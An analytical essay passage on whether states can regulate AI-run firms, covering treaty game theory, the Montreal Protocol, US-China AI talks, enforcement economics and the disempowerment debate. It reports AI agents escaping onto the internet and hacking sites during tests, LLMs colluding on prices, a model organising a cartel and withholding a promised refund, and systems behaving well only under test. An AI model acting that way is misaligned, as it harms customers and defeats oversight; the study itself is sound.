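None of this provides an authority to enforce rules between states. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that rivalry will eventually push states into forming one, because it makes war more and more destructive. Even if he is right, that does not help a government that has to decide about AI this decade. But the need for ever-higher enforcers can end short of a world state if countries make an agreement that each would rather keep than break.

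### Two games

Suppose two rival countries agree that no company will release a powerful AI system until outside testers have passed it. The table shows a score for how well each country does in two versions of this situation.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both break it | 2 each | 2 each |
| One breaks it alone | 5 for the breaker, 0 for the other | 3 for the breaker, 0 for the other |

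In the first game, countries face the same problem as the dye makers. Breaking the rule earns a country 5 instead of 4 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival breaks it, so both break it and get 2 each.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare. Here a country whose rival keeps the rule does better by keeping it too, scoring 4 instead of 3. If it thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, keeping the rule scores 4*p* on average and breaking it scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Keeping is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If early warning of a breach let the betrayed country limit its losses and score 1 instead of 0, keeping would be better when *p* is above one-half. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar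 comparison for arms races and concluded that states cooperate more easily when being cheated harms them less.

The two games differ only in what a country gets by breaking the rule alone. That depends on how big a lead it would gain, how long the lead would last, and how much of the damage from an untested system would fall on the country itself. Agence France-Presse reported, in an analysis carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in October 2026, that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had got onto the internet by themselves during tests and broken into dozens of websites. A government worried about its own companies' systems has a reason to test them even if its rival does not.

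Countries can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose the rivalry has an even chance of continuing after each year, so it lasts two years on average, and that if one country breaks the rule, the other stops keeping it the next year. If both countries keep the rule, each can expect 4 points a year for two years, or 8 in all. A country that breaks it gets 5 in the first year and then 2 a year for an average of one more year, or 7 in all. But if the other side takes two years to notice, the country that breaks the rule can expect 8.5, more than it would get by keeping it. Inspection can therefore determine whether an agreement holds. Retaliation won't deter cheating, however, if the first country to cheat wins permanently.

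### Does the race have a finish line?

In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says he expects the way people use AI in their jobs to matter much more for the economy as a whole than which country reached the frontier first. He compares AI models to cars whose top speed rises from 300 to 500 miles an hour. The extra speed matters to racing drivers, as the best model does for cybersecurity and some research, but most people can manage with something much slower. He thinks a country can protect a small lead at most, because it is almost impossible to stop knowledge from spreading.

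Furman grants that the second-best system may not work in cybersecurity and military espionage, so he thinks the claim that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere. He also thinks it is a convenient excuse for companies that don't want to slow down and politicians who dislike regulation.

President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to GZERO Media. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two reasons to take this view seriously. AI could become the main source of a country's economic strength if it automates labour, and a country could also use it to dominate its rivals militarily. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes a related belief in the industry that the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. Its author doubts this and expects competitors to follow within a month or two unless the leader disables or destroys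 them.

The record so far favours Furman. The leading companies keep changing places, and Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones. But a six-month gap would matter much more if AI began improving itself quickly. Mint's exception is also serious, since a short lead in hacking might be enough to cripple a rival's data centres. The finish line would then be the moment when one country could stop the others from catching up. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals would sabotage a project before it got that far. That threat makes breaking the rule alone less attractive, but it could also start a war.

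*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that a country can have both security and regulation, because the only advantage worth having is the ability to use powerful technology while managing its risks, and regulation makes this possible. This is convincing for tests that keep faulty systems out of a country's hospitals or army, but less so for a rule that stops companies from training larger models, which limits capability by design. Two countries can therefore each prefer to require testing as long as the other does (a stag hunt), yet each have reason to break a pause on training whatever the other does (a prisoner's dilemma).

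### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

Rival states have solved a similar problem before. In 1987, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs while it benefited from the ozone layer that others protected, and could even have attracted CFC factories from the countries that signed.

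The protocol therefore banned members from importing CFCs from non-members, and later from exporting CFCs to them or importing their products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out would lose much of its market as more countries joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these provisions made countries want to join once enough others had. In the table above, a trade penalty worth 2 points would lower the reward for breaking the rule alone from 5 to 3 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Rich countries also set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of doing without CFCs. Every country eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by the middle of this century.

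As in the dye makers' case, the trade provisions had a gap. They didn't cover goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. Members considered banning these goods but decided that it wasn't feasible. Cheating was easier to detect, because CFCs stay in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was again releasing one of the banned chemicals. A year later they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

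The CFC negotiators had advantages that negotiators of an AI treaty would lack. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. American officials had calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. No government thought that CFCs would decide a war. Trade penalties could work against a small country that sold untested AI systems, but they would be much harder to impose on the United States or China. They would also have no effect on a system that an army keeps for its own use.

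### What governments regulate while they compete

China has passed binding AI rules despite its rivalry with America. According to 24 Chasa, companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Since July 2026, rules have forbidden AI companions to simulate a romantic relationship with a minor and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours. Nobody may clone a real person without consent.

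All of these rules concern how people in China use AI. Beijing's 2023 rules on generative AI also exempted systems that companies develop without offering them to the Chinese public. Analysts at the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in 24 Chasa, say that deliberately slowing AI down is not part of China's main policy. The rules also serve the government's own interests, because AI-generated content comes under the same strict control as everything else online. The regress objection denies only that a state can set goals under competition, and the rules show that it can, though they give little evidence of whether its citizens chose those goals.

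The American government has been blunter about its priorities. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No federal law requires independent checks on the most powerful models before release, though since June companies have been able to submit them to the government voluntarily up to 30 days in advance. Trump wanted Congress to cancel the states' AI laws, but it has refused. One of these laws, in California, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies and report the most serious incidents.

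### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

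On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power they were not allowed to buy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

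The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

The next day Bessent was more definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide about life and death")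 observes that the Chinese account doesn't mention limits on military systems. It also recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel resembles a stag hunt. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power station by accident, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was not an attack, and neither would gain much by staying silent. The military pledge is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. An army that lets machines decide may react faster than one that waits for an officer, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a machine or an officer made the decision. The two sides kept competing over capability while they talked, as the new chip restrictions show.

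So far the talks have led to no published rule that binds an AI company. That is only weak evidence that the two countries can't agree on one, because two months is a short time. Negotiations for the 1987 missile treaty began in 1981.

### Which market rules rivalry strains most

Rivalry between states makes it hardest to maintain rules that slow AI capability, such as a limit on the computing power used for training or a long compulsory wait before release. A country that follows these rules gives up some of the capability it is competing for, and a rival that broke them alone might gain a military advantage. AI companies have asked for a slower pace, but each government would want to know that the other was enforcing it. Countries that are behind also object that a shared slowdown would keep them behind. 24 Chasa reports that European companies fear a slowdown would help the American giants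 entrench their dominance. Some people in China also find a slowdown hard to justify, because American export controls have held back their AI industry for years. The leading country might have to compensate those behind, perhaps with access to chips, as the ozone fund compensated poorer countries.

Rivalry between states puts much less strain on consumer protection rules, which China, the European Union and California have all passed. A rule on AI companions, for example, applies to every firm that sells in the market, so domestic firms don't lose customers at home to foreign ones. It also doesn't apply to military systems.

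Rules that divide the gains from AI are also fairly safe in the short run. Governments can place a steady tax on the profits that owners take out of AI-run firms and pay the money to citizens without making any model less capable, although they still have to deal with tax competition. MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a slower danger. Over twenty years, a country that shares generously may fall behind one that reinvests everything, so rivals might eventually need an agreement on sharing too.

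A tax on automated tasks falls between these cases. It leaves research alone but slows the use of AI in ordinary firms. If Furman is right that the wider economy depends mainly on that use, a government may worry about falling behind in it. The filter rule should be much easier to keep, because a country's security doesn't depend on cheap dye. It could become harder to keep if the river also cooled a data centre that the army relied on.

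## Whether AI-run firms obey the rules

Suppose a country passes the filter rule, its rivals pass the same one, and the dye makers stay. The river gets cleaner only if the firms keep their filters running. The compliance premise is that they will, or that governments can make them.

### When it pays to break a rule

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker based a theory of punishment on a simple comparison. A firm that cares only about profit obeys a rule when

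chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a dye factory saves £1 million a year by switching off its filter. Inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching it in any year, and the fine is £5 million. Cheating therefore costs the firm an average of £500,000 a year in fines but saves it £1 million, so it leaves the filter off. The fine would have to exceed £10 million to make cheating unprofitable.

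AI could raise or lower the fine needed to deter a firm from breaking the rules. If an AI system learned to predict inspections and ran the filter only on inspection days, the chance of detection might fall to 2%, and the fine would have to exceed £50 million. If cheap sensors in the river raised the chance to 50%, any fine over £2 million would be enough.

Faster adaptation matters most where a rule has gaps. If a regulator takes a year to close each loophole and a firm's lawyers take a year to find the next one, the firm can exploit a loophole half the time. If the firm uses AI that finds the next one in a month, it can do so for twelve of every thirteen months. Larger fines would not help, because using a loophole doesn't break a rule.

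A court can't collect a £50 million fine from a company worth £20 million. If that company has a 2% chance of being caught each year, it risks at most £400,000 a year on average, so it gains by cheating whenever cheating earns more than that, however large the fine is on paper.

On Alchian's account, whether cheating brings in more than the expected fine matters even if no firm works it out, because firms that happen to cheat profitably will grow. But a firm's growth depends on what it has actually lost so far. If cheats have a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year, about a third are still uncaught after ten years. By then they may have driven honest firms out of business, even if the fine was large enough to deter any firm that weighed it against the profit.

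Human managers have cheated in this way. In 2015 the American government accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. Regulators had missed it because they tested cars in laboratories under fixed conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

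The diesel emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, so the penalty was large enough to deter cheating, but the people responsible presumably thought nobody would catch them. American power stations had much less chance of hiding their sulphur emissions, because instruments in their chimneys measured them continuously.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing offers the best evidence on how AI systems treat rules, because researchers can watch them set prices in simulated markets. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices, but it generally lets a firm watch and match a rival's prices. Prosecutors need proof of an agreement, such as an email or witness testimony, to convict a cartel. Economists call coordination without an agreement "tacit collusion".

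In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs would collude in this way. In their basic market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Under their demand formula, competing firms would charge about 1.47 each, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 22 per round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.92 can earn 41, a gain of 7. But if the rival retaliates and both charge the competitive price for just one round, the firm loses more than the 7 it gained.

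Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. The programs started with no information about the market, couldn't communicate, and learned by trial and error. They settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Collusion was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though, and few real firms could experiment for that long.

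Some evidence from real markets concerns German petrol stations, which could readily buy pricing software from about 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that stations with local competitors earned higher margins after adopting it, while stations without competitors did not. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software, by 28% according to an early version of the study. Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

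Language models don't need the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The model received prices from up to 100 past rounds and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a machine.

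Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two sets of instructions. One set stressed profit again, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. To find out why, they went back to earlier rounds, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the market again. The model then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with the much more capable GPT-5.2 and found the same pattern.

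A shopkeeper who lets an AI model set prices could end up in something like a cartel without wanting to. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But if two firms' models arrive at high prices independently, there may be no agreement to prosecute, and the expected penalty is close to zero.

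Not every AI-run market ends up this way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper firm gets every customer. Most older learning programs end up pricing close to cost in such a market. Language models that set a price every round after seeing the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high. But models that revised their pricing only every 25 rounds, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other.

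The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding rivals' prices would be enough. In some mixed markets, one model kept returning to a high price while the other priced just below it, and both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator judging a pricing system has to check how the firm has set it up, as well as its model and instructions.

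Legislatures can widen the rules. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools several landlords' data. A ban like that doesn't cover two firms whose separate models read each other's public prices.

When AI systems can talk to one another, some collude openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs described a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, persuaded its three rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund and never paid it. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. Both tests pushed the models hard towards profit. Andon Labs told its models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance,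 so a model with ordinary instructions might behave better.

A prosecutor could use such messages to prove an agreement, but would find no similar evidence in the markets that Fish and colleagues ran. If the authorities catch only the models that write to each other, competition will favour those that can collude without doing so.

Successful collusion also weakens the selection premise. Dye makers that share a monopoly's profits could afford filters because no rival would undercut them. But if they care only about profit, they still have no reason to install any.

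### Whom can a court punish?

Several AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers. If an AI-run firm did something similar, a court could hold its owner or the AI's developer liable, or seize the firm's assets.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider a rule that every agent must have a registered human or company responsible for all its actions. This would encourage owners to choose and supervise their systems carefully. But the law rarely holds people responsible for what they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an AI system to make $1 million may foresee very little of what it does. Many offences also require intent, which is hard to apply to AI (*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026). The owners of a limited company can also usually lose no more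 than they invested in it.

A developer can fix a fault in its model for every customer at once. If developers had to pay for the violations their models commit, they would add the expected cost to their prices, and customers would pay something like a Pigouvian tax. But a developer can't watch how every customer sets up its model, and the pricing experiments show how much the setup can matter. Customers can also modify models that developers release for anyone to download.

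Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts should be able to take an AI-run firm's assets. They compare AI agents to employees. If a shop worker attacks someone, punishing only the employer would do little good, because the worker knows what he is planning and can simply choose not to do it. They argue that the law likewise needs a way to deter AI systems directly, since their owners can't review every decision.

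With AI, even identifying the wrongdoer is hard, because one job may pass through dozens of copies of several models, some of which no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. To solve this, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", the AI-run company with registered human owners that they found missing from Argentina's bill. The AI manager that holds its digital key can give other systems limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100. The A-corp is responsible for everything anyone does with its key or those permissions, and can't plead that a subordinate exceeded its orders.

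If an A-corp breaks the law, a court can confiscate its money and computing power. The AI systems running it need both to achieve almost any goal, so they have a reason to prevent violations even if they don't care about the law. Arbel and colleagues expect competition to help, because an A-corp that gives its key to unreliable systems will waste its assets and eventually fail.

The threat of confiscation works only if the A-corp has enough to lose. If dumping waste saves an A-corp £1 million a year and the chance of detection is one in ten, confiscation deters it only if it has more than £10 million in assets. Its owners could keep it poor by withdrawing the profits every year, or close it and run the same AI under a new name. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability as the default but let courts pursue owners who leave an A-corp with too little money. Compulsory insurance would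 be a more direct remedy. The signed record of who authorised what would also help investigators once they had a reason to look.

Arbel and colleagues also respond to the concern that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. They argue that without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. A government can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This might reduce production less than taxing people does, since an AI system may not value leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical industries, or let A-corps grow only if they have a good record.

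This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a ban on A-corps would keep wealth in ordinary people's hands, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that people will keep enough power to pass such laws. A government that depended on taxes from A-corps would have the same reason to spare them that the minister had for dropping the filter rule.

### AI that refuses to break the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even ones that would benefit the people they work for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they base this on the law governing human agents, who have to obey the law whatever their employer wants. Without that duty, an employer could profit by having someone else do the harm.

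Law-following AI could make firms more law-abiding. A foreman told to dump waste in a river might refuse, or he might comply to keep his job. A model that reliably refused would do so on every shift and at every plant that used it. Such a model would have refused to write the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests, provided it could recognize what the software was for.

An AI system that follows the law will still use gaps in it. It could build the longer outflow pipe, or keep prices high as long as it made no agreement to do so. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that laws written for people may fail when AI systems act faster than people or in much greater numbers. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets. Lawmakers would have to revise these rules even if the AI systems obeyed them.

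AI can also make compliance cheaper. A dye works could have software check every discharge against its permit and send the readings straight to the regulator. If AI cut the cost of running the filter from £1 million a year to £400,000, a fine of just over £4 million would deter cheating at the original rate of detection.

Regulators can also examine an AI-run firm in ways they can't examine a human-run one. Fish and colleagues returned their models to an earlier point with different plans to see what they would have charged, which nobody can do with a human manager. A competition authority could require firms to make their pricing systems available for similar tests. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes simulations by Carlos Eduardo Veras Neves and Tanise Brandao Bussmann meant to help detect the conditions in which algorithms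 collude.

Like Volkswagen's software, an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Inspectors would need to compare the test results with the firm's actual prices, as the researchers in West Virginia compared cars' emissions in the laboratory with their emissions on the road.

### What happens to the firm that refuses

Suppose one dye works uses an AI system that will not break the law, and its rivals use systems that will. If cheating saves £1 million a year and carries a one-in-ten chance of a £5 million fine, the rivals come out £500,000 a year ahead on average. The owner of the law-abiding works then has a reason to switch to a less scrupulous model. If the fine were £12 million, the rivals would lose £200,000 a year on average by cheating, and the law-abiding works would have the advantage. So law-following AI does well in the market only where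 the rules are already strong enough to deter cheating.

Developers face the same pressure, since a model that strictly follows the law may lose customers to one more willing to break it. In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) concludes that no such rejection has happened. Some buyers, such as a bank that could lose its licence, will still want a law-abiding model, but a dye works that inspectors rarely visit may not.

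Homann's answer would be to make law-following AI a framework rule, so that nobody could sell a model in the country unless it followed the law. This would be easier to enforce than the filter rule in one respect, because inspectors would have to test the models of a few large developers instead of visiting thousands of factories.

The weak point is models that anyone can download and change. Arbel and colleagues mention a model released by OpenAI that users have altered to remove most of its safeguards. A dye works could run such a model on its own computers. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for some kinds of work, much as they license doctors. A government could likewise forbid factories to use unlicensed models, but inspectors would then have to find the factories that did. A fine would again deter a dye works only if the fine multiplied by the chance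 of detection exceeded what the firm gained from using the model.

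## Whether the state and the economy can correct each other

A fine deters the dye factory only if a government sets it high enough, pays inspectors and collects the money. A minister who depends on the dye makers' taxes may do none of this, and then the compliance premise fails because the independence premise failed first. If one failure tends to cause the next, testing each premise separately, as if the others held, makes the argument look safer than it is.

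People have usually relied on one institution to correct another. Parliament intervened when mills overworked children, and taxpayers made kings account for their overspending. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will still be able to correct each other once AI does most of the work.

### How failures spread

They argue that influence between institutions can harm people as easily as serve them. A government can tax the dye makers to clean up a river, but the dye makers can also spend their profits to get a friendlier government. If AI-run firms earn more, they can spend more on politics, win rules that favour automation and earn more again. The links between the state and the economy help people only while the institution that still serves them is the stronger one.

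They also claim that using the state to correct the economy makes people depend more on the state. If government payments replace lost wages, people are no poorer, but they now have to rely on the government for everything they used to get from employers.

They also argue that the same incentives act on the state and the economy. A firm replaces its staff with AI because AI is faster and cheaper, and a ministry has the same reason to replace its officials. Investors add to the pressure. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and a co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that investors would question funding people who will be less competitive than a fully automated alternative.

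The state and the economy are much more likely to fail together if their failures have a common cause. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of ceasing to serve people. If the risks are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 25. If the same pressure drives both, the chance could be as high as one in five.

Competition puts more pressure on firms than on states to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps human managers may close within a few years, while the main effect of keeping human judges is slower courts. States rarely collapse because they are inefficient, so the economy will probably change first, and a government that still answers to voters would have some time to act.

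### Living on redistributed profits

Suppose AI replaces a woman who earned £30,000 a year at a dye works, and the government taxes AI-run firms to pay her the same amount. While she had the job, she could claim benefits if the works closed, and she still had her wage if the government cut benefits. She could also strike or move to another employer. If the government now cuts her payment to £20,000, she can vote, protest or sue, but she can no longer strike or fall back on a wage.

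Her spending gives her little protection. Each firm wants her custom, so she still influences what firms make. But firms as a group fund her £30,000 through their taxes and then have to produce the goods she buys with it. If the payments and the tax both ended, they would lose her custom but still be better off. Unlike her old employer, which had a reason to keep paying her, the taxed firms have a reason to lobby against the payments.

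This means that the form of the payment matters. It isn't a reason not to pay her, since without the money she would be destitute as well as powerless.

If she owned shares that paid £30,000 a year, the government couldn't reduce her income by leaving it out of a budget. It would have to raise taxes on dividends or confiscate the shares, and wealthy shareholders would oppose both to protect their own income. But she could sell her shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for stakes in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and managers and financiers ended up with much of the country's industry. Banning sales would prevent that, but the shares could still lose their value if newer firms took over the business. In the same interview Duvenaud compared people today to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections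 but mostly missed out on the new wealth. A fund that keeps buying into new firms would help, as long as those firms sold shares to the public.

A constitutional entitlement protects people differently, and its wording matters, as Alaska shows. The state's constitution protects the oil fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the yearly dividend. Opponents of a 2016 cut to the dividend sued, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the payment needed the legislature's approval like any other spending. A clause guaranteeing the dividend could have changed the result.

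Shares and constitutional rights both depend on the government obeying the courts. They make taking away people's income slower and more visible, which gives people time to resist while their votes still count, but they don't give the government a new reason to need the public.

### Taxes and limits as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues discuss limiting what AI systems may decide or own and taxing the revenue they produce, but regard such measures mostly as stopgaps. Firms and countries that adopt them give up some of the wealth or power that AI offers, so those that relax them gain an advantage over those that don't. Countries would have to agree on the limits, and the temptation to break the agreement would grow as AI improved.

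This argument is more convincing for some measures than for others. A rule that every firm must have human managers becomes more expensive each year as AI managers get better. A steady tax on the profits that owners take out of firms doesn't reduce the return on investment, so there is less pressure to abandon it. A temporary measure can also be valuable if people use the time to obtain something more durable, such as a constitutional right to a dividend.

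The paper also calls for strengthening people's influence directly, for example through AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the pace of events. Some of the paper's critics think such delegates would solve the whole problem. That disagreement goes back to a 2021 story about companies.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, a computer scientist who works on risks from AI, wrote the story. In it, AI learns to manage companies, and those that don't adopt it lose to those that do. AI then takes over engineering and other jobs. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can build almost anything without outside help. Critch called them the "production web". They sell people very cheap goods, but even their own boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies use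 up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't. Critch thought competition to produce would lead to this outcome regardless of which companies took part or which jobs AI took first.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why any company in the story would do this. If its AI systems want what the shareholders want, the company will automate, trade and reinvest as fast as its rivals, then give the shareholders the proceeds. Competition explains why firms produce so much, but not why their owners never get to spend the proceeds. An aligned chief executive would tell the board if the oxygen was running out.

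Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. At first, he suggested, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that kept them on its own would fall behind its competitors, and competition law discourages companies from agreeing to keep them. Small errors then add up. If a system is 99.99% reliable on each decision, its chance of making a million decisions without an error is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero.

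To Christiano, a system that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment, so he concluded that the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that alignment had failed. Critch could reply that competition had made the boards accept the failure. The two were closer on this point than they sounded, and they differed mainly over whether better alignment or better cooperation would do more to prevent such a failure.

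They also disagreed about how much caring about people puts a firm at a disadvantage. Critch feared that firms with no aim except growth would outcompete firms that also valued human lives. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, her share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his case. But the result depends heavily on how much less she reinvests than her rivals. If she reinvested 80% and they reinvested everything, she would keep only about a sixth of her original share after the same growth.

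Critch replied that the parts of each company or country devoted to production might cooperate with each other better than their owners would, because simple aims are easier to bargain over than complicated ones such as good family relationships. Christiano asked for an example. Suppose America and China each have an industry making widgets. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would drive it out of business. A firm that sold its methods at the best price would survive, but its American owners would want that too. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, though if both gained, their owners would also gain.

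The later pricing experiments with language models fit Christiano's account of shareholders. Automated firms can cooperate in ways nobody planned, but in these experiments the cooperation made the owners richer at their customers' expense.

But another participant pointed out a gap in Christiano's argument. A company that maximises its share price can still harm its shareholders, for instance by poisoning the air they breathe. In principle an aligned firm would take account of this, but a shareholder who owns a thousandth of the dye works bears all her own illness and gets only a thousandth of the savings. Most of the other victims own no shares, so the firm can be perfectly loyal to its owners and still ruin the river for everybody else.

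The researcher Carl Shulman expected governments to step in before things got that far. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China produce about two-fifths of the world's output and have an even larger share of AI and computing. They have regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than human extinction. He thought they would be able and willing to stop it if their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming. Critch still put the chance that rival cultures would race each other into extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3%. These are personal guesses, and Shulman's answer also assumes that rival states can bargain, contrary to the regress objection.

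### Would well-advised people notice?

The dispute resumed in 2025 when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people with aligned AI systems would ask them where a new way of running a company or government would lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that people would lose control. Even shareholders and politicians who weren't public-spirited would listen to a warning that they were about to lose power, because they want to keep it. If some organisations escaped control anyway, the rest of society could take them to court.

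Fabien Roger, another critic, asked why no politician would win an election by promising to stop a policy that obviously starved voters to benefit machines. He thought power was more likely to end up with a few people than with no one.

One reply was that governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little. Another was that even presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead, so they may not be free to follow good advice. Advisers may not be free to give it either, because an AI system that the government supervises may decline to help if the only way to keep control is to overhaul the government.

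Duvenaud confirmed that he and his co-authors were making the stronger claim that even fully aligned personal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems like the one the dye makers face. He added that he wasn't certain, because the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. He imagined neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they can't withdraw, or reject a complicated treaty for fear that a cleverer side had hidden a trap in it.

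He also compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, who can see that the city wants the land. But these representatives cannot earn as much as people who work only for themselves, so they slowly lose influence. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell the forest and then go broke paying rent.

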